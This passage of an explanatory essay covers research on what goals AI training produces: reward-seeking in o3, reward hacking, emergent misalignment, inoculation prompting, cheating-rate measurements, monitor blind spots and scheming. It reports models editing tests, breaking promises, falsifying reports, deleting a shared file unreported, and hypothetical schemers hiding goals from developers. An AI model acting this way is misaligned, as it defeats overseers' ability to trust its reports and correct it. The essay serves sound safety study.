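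They applied the method to four copies of OpenAI's o3 model, saved at different stages of a training run for capability that included no safety training. The gap in the grader's favour tended to grow during training. When the documents set two other parties against each other, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, the gap changed comparatively little.

The researchers then replaced coding style with honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain file-editing tool, and afterwards found that it could finish its task only by using it. It broke the promise this often:

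| | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants finishing |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late model's behaviour in both columns fits following the grader. If it had wanted above all to finish the task, it would have broken its promise in both, and if it had cared mainly about honesty or its developers' wishes, it would have kept the promise in the first. The early model's behaviour depended much less on the grader, with a gap of 16 points compared with 78 for the late model. The pattern was similar in a second task, which the model could finish only by falsifying a report.

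The evidence comes from a single training run, and the increase was weaker or uncertain on two of the four main coding tests. Training on the documents may have changed more than the intended belief. Højmark and colleagues also needed many attempts to make the method reliable, so if a new model showed no gap, it would be hard to tell whether the model was not reward-seeking or the documents had not worked. However, they could check the method on models trained towards a known goal, which most studies of animals cannot do. They trained one model to please the user, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership, and on short programming tasks the method correctly identified the favoured party each time. On three other sets of tasks, the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader.

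### How cheating spreads to other behaviour

A model can learn a trick without learning anything about rewards. It might mark every difficult test as one to skip, much as a frog snaps at every speck. To find out whether learning to cheat has wider effects, Højmark and colleagues used two models that Redwood Research had trained on programming tasks. The reward depended only on whether the tests passed, and both models learned to edit the test files.

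In one of them, gpt-oss-120b, the average gap in the grader's favour on a question of coding style rose from 33 to 86 percentage points. In the other, Kimi K2.5, it rose only from 2 to 15. The invented documents said nothing about editing tests, so the first model seems to have learned something broader than a trick, perhaps a general readiness to do what graders reward. The second changed much less after similar training, which matched Redwood's impression that it had internalized the cheating less. The same sort of reward can evidently produce different dispositions in different networks.

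Other effects have no obvious connection with reward. In 2025, researchers found that models trained on insecure computer code also gave hostile answers to unrelated questions, some of which promoted anti-human views. They call this emergent misalignment. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, produced it with insecure code, with examples of reward hacking, and even with harmless examples of odd taste, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. They suggest that the model treats the examples as a sign of ill intent and shifts its whole character to match. If so, what a model learns from an act depends partly on the character it associates with that act.

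### The same examples under a different instruction

This suggests asking the model for the bad behaviour during training, a remedy researchers call inoculation prompting. If the model is told to misbehave, the instruction is enough to explain its misbehaviour, and there is less reason for its character to change.

Tan and colleagues illustrate inoculation with GPT-4.1, which they trained on answers to maths problems written in Spanish and in capital letters. Without inoculation, the model picked up both habits. When every training example began with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", and the instruction was later removed, the model answered in English but still often used capitals. When the instruction mentioned capitals instead, the same training answers taught the model to use Spanish but almost never capitals. Training with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant"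 greatly reduced emergent misalignment in all three experiments on it, though the models still learned the narrow habit they were trained on, such as writing insecure code. Tan and colleagues think that an instruction makes the trait less surprising, so training has less to change in the model as a whole.

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, tried the method on cheating itself. They trained a small model on programming answers that contained only the result needed to pass one visible test and would fail on other inputs. After ordinary training, the model cheated the same way on new problems. When the training prompts asked for code that worked only on the visible test, the model cheated less and solved more problems properly. Two of the four instructions they tried made it better at programming than it was before training, even though every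 training example was a cheat. Instructions unrelated to cheating worked much worse.

The same paper includes a case like the coin. The researchers trained a model to score restaurant reviews from 0 to 4, using data in which every review that mentioned ambiance had a 3 or 4 and all the others scored lower. After ordinary training, the model did badly on reviews with the opposite pattern because it had learned to rely on ambiance. The researchers recovered most of the lost accuracy by adding an instruction during training to give higher scores to reviews that mentioned ambiance, then removing it for the test. However, developers must know about the misleading cue in advance to use this method, and exact wording can matter. In an experiment on flattery, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked well, but changing "Behave" to "Respond" made it much less effective.

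The models in both papers learned by copying fixed examples, not by earning rewards through trial and error. Strictly, then, the papers show only that training on the same outputs can produce different habits, depending on a sentence that came before those outputs. This is still a serious problem for anyone who hopes to predict a system's goal from the outputs that training favoured.

The habits may also be hidden rather than absent. *Conditional misalignment* (2026), by Jan Dubiński and colleagues, reports that GPT-4.1 models inoculated with the "malicious, evil assistant" instruction still gave misaligned answers under some harmless instructions. Tan and colleagues found that telling an inoculated model "You write insecure code" could bring back hostile answers on other subjects, although its training had not included this instruction. Someone who tested these models only in the usual way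 would have missed this, just as nobody could have seen a jewel beetle's readiness to mount brown glass before there were bottles.

### What cheating rates reveal

Companies and independent testers now measure how often AI agents cheat. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Among models from November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, its GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1%, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. Google's earlier Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8% (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*).

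According to Faisal, Gray Swan's rate counts cases where an agent tampers with the scoring, reaches a goal in a way that defeats its point, or crosses a boundary it should respect. In one scenario, an agent has to free up space in shared storage. One agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting the deletion. The rate doesn't show whether that agent wanted a good score, wanted only to finish the job, or failed to consider whether anybody needed the file.

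Different patterns of cheating can also produce the same average. A model that always cheated in two of the 25 scenarios and never in the others would have a rate of 8%, and so would a model that cheated in 8% of its runs in every scenario. The first might have a specific aim that those two scenarios trigger, while the second seems more like a model that lapses occasionally. We could infer more about a model's goals from its results in each scenario than from its overall rate.

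Context can greatly change how often AI agents cheat. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments on 20,111 agents based on six leading models. The agents worked in teams with a shared record of submissions. When Vaid told them that work passing the visible tests would count as accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, when the record was empty. Among agents who had seen a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. Among agents who had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of those whose earlier record had been empty.

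Vaid also varied only the label on the cheat. If agents cheat because they want acceptance, a cheat marked "rejected" should put them off. The label did matter, since nearly every agent copied a cheat marked "accepted", but most also copied one marked "rejected". Some of the cheating looks like imitation of a teammate rather than pursuit of a reward. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

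Testers can miss cheating as well. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) uses a language model to read all of an agent's reasoning and actions and flag any action that breaks the rules or goes beyond the permitted scope. It treats its results as lower bounds because the monitor misses some cases. An agent that got better at hiding its cheating would therefore appear to cheat less.

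High rates of cheating are therefore more informative than low ones. A model that cheats in more than half of its runs is not guided only by a wish to do what the user intended. We would expect a rate of 0.8% from a model that wants to do the task honestly, but also from one that follows its grader and believes the grader punishes cheating. The late o3 model kept its promise 91% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, and by that measure alone it would have seemed fairly trustworthy.

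### Predicting motives from selection alone

A network's behaviour in training might narrow the range of goals it could have, but does not settle which one it has. Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research try to narrow that range in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, an essay from December 2025. Their principle is that a motivation gains influence over a network if it leads to behaviour that training selects. They observe that people have made very different predictions about powerful AIs. Some expect them to want reward for its own sake, some expect a collection of habits, each tied to a particular kind of situation, and some expect an almost arbitrary long-term goal. All three predictions are justified by the claim that an AI with that motivation would behave in ways that training rewards.

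A network with an arbitrary long-term goal would do well in training if it understood its situation. Bad behaviour would lead the developers to change it, and a changed network might no longer pursue the goal, so it has a reason to behave as they wish until they can no longer interfere. Joe Carlsmith calls such a network a schemer, and in the 2023 report *Scheming AIs* compared it with other networks that training would reward about equally. Applied to the network that writes software, the comparison looks like this:

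| What the network wants | When it could secretly edit a test | When nobody will ever score the task |
|---|---|---|
| To solve the user's problem | Leaves the test alone | Does the task |
| To make tests pass | Edits the test | Makes any tests pass and ignores the rest |
| To earn reward | Edits the test if this will raise its score | Has no reason to do the task |
| To gain power later, for some other goal | Does whatever will keep the developers' trust | Does whatever serves that goal |

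If the tests are sound and someone always checks, all four write good programs. Selection on behaviour alone therefore cannot favour one over the others, so something else has to. The same was true of a bee that wants efficiency and a bee that wants inefficiency but always does what it likes least.

Carlsmith considers several factors that might determine which goal training produces. One is that a great many long-term goals would give a network a reason to scheme, while few goals match what the developers intended, so picking at random among goals that score well would probably produce a schemer. But training changes the network in small steps from a starting point full of human concepts, and may reach a simpler motive first. A schemer also has to do extra reasoning to work out why it should behave well, and training may favour networks that skip this. Selection can act on that difference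 even when behaviour is identical, just as natural selection could favour one of two bees that behave alike if its brain used less energy. Carlsmith put the chance of scheming at about 25%, assuming that developers used ordinary methods to train goal-directed AIs sophisticated enough to scheme.

The experiments with o3 are evidence that training can strengthen a tendency to follow the grader. They do not show whether the model valued the grader's approval in itself or as a means to something else, and Højmark and colleagues define reward-seeking to include both. To distinguish them, researchers would need a situation in which pleasing the grader no longer served any other goal.

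A later essay, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, stresses that motives that look almost the same in training can lead to very different results once the system is in use. It also identifies an important omission, which is how a system's reflection on its own motives might change them. A person who understands why bitter leaves taste bad can decide to eat them anyway. Similarly, a model that reasoned about where its motives came from might revise them, and training would not have selected the revised motives.

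### Lessons for choosing an objective

Developers can reward the final outcome or useful steps towards it. The simulated animals did better with a small penalty for thirst than with a reward for eating alone, because the penalty helped them learn sooner what led to food. Rewards for steps can also go wrong. In 2016 Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, described an agent playing a boat-racing game that gave points for hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared, and it scored about 20% more than human players without finishing the race. Rewarding only the outcome would have avoided this, but Redwood's models were rewarded only for the outcome and learned to edit the tests. In both cases, the score could go up while the work got worse. Developers can look for such opportunities before training,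 whichever kind of reward they choose.

Developers can also train the system in situations where the candidate goals lead to different acts. If the coin is somewhere other than the end in one level out of 20, an agent that always runs to the end misses about 5% of the possible reward, and training can correct this. Langosco and colleagues found that moving the coin in even a small share of the training levels made the agent less likely to miss it. This method suits a cue such as the end of the level, but Højmark and colleagues explain why it may fail with reward-seeking. Every new training situation comes with a grader, and a network that correctly predicts what the grader will reward will do well in all of them. Reward-seeking and the intended goal lead to different acts only when the grader is wrong, and training then rewards the wrong act. Developers can still use such situations to test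 a network, as long as they don't train on the results.

A system's reward therefore doesn't tell us what its goal is. The agent in the video game ran past the coin even though its reward was faultless, and GPT-4.1 learned different habits from the same Spanish answers. But a system may still come to care about reward, and this is the simplest description of how the late o3 model behaved.

A goal that differs from the intended one is not always dangerous. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* compares some unintended preferences to hunger. Selection made people care a great deal about eating enough, which causes little trouble where food is cheap. An AI that wanted a high score might be harmless if its developers gave it one, so that it had nothing to gain by escaping their control. This could work only for a preference with a limit. Eating ends hunger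 for a while, but a male jewel beetle's liking for large females seems to have no upper limit, and neither would an AI's desire for as much reward as possible.

Armstrong and Mindermann argued that human values differ from what selection favoured in our ancestors, and the evidence about family size and sperm donation supports them. The difference matters for building an AI that serves human values, because people's choices are so inconsistent that a designer might try to infer their values from evolution instead. An assistant that took fitness to be what people value would advise the couple with two children to stop using contraception, and it would have to count their refusal as a mistake. Evolution can still help to explain where a desire came from and whether it makes sense in present conditions.
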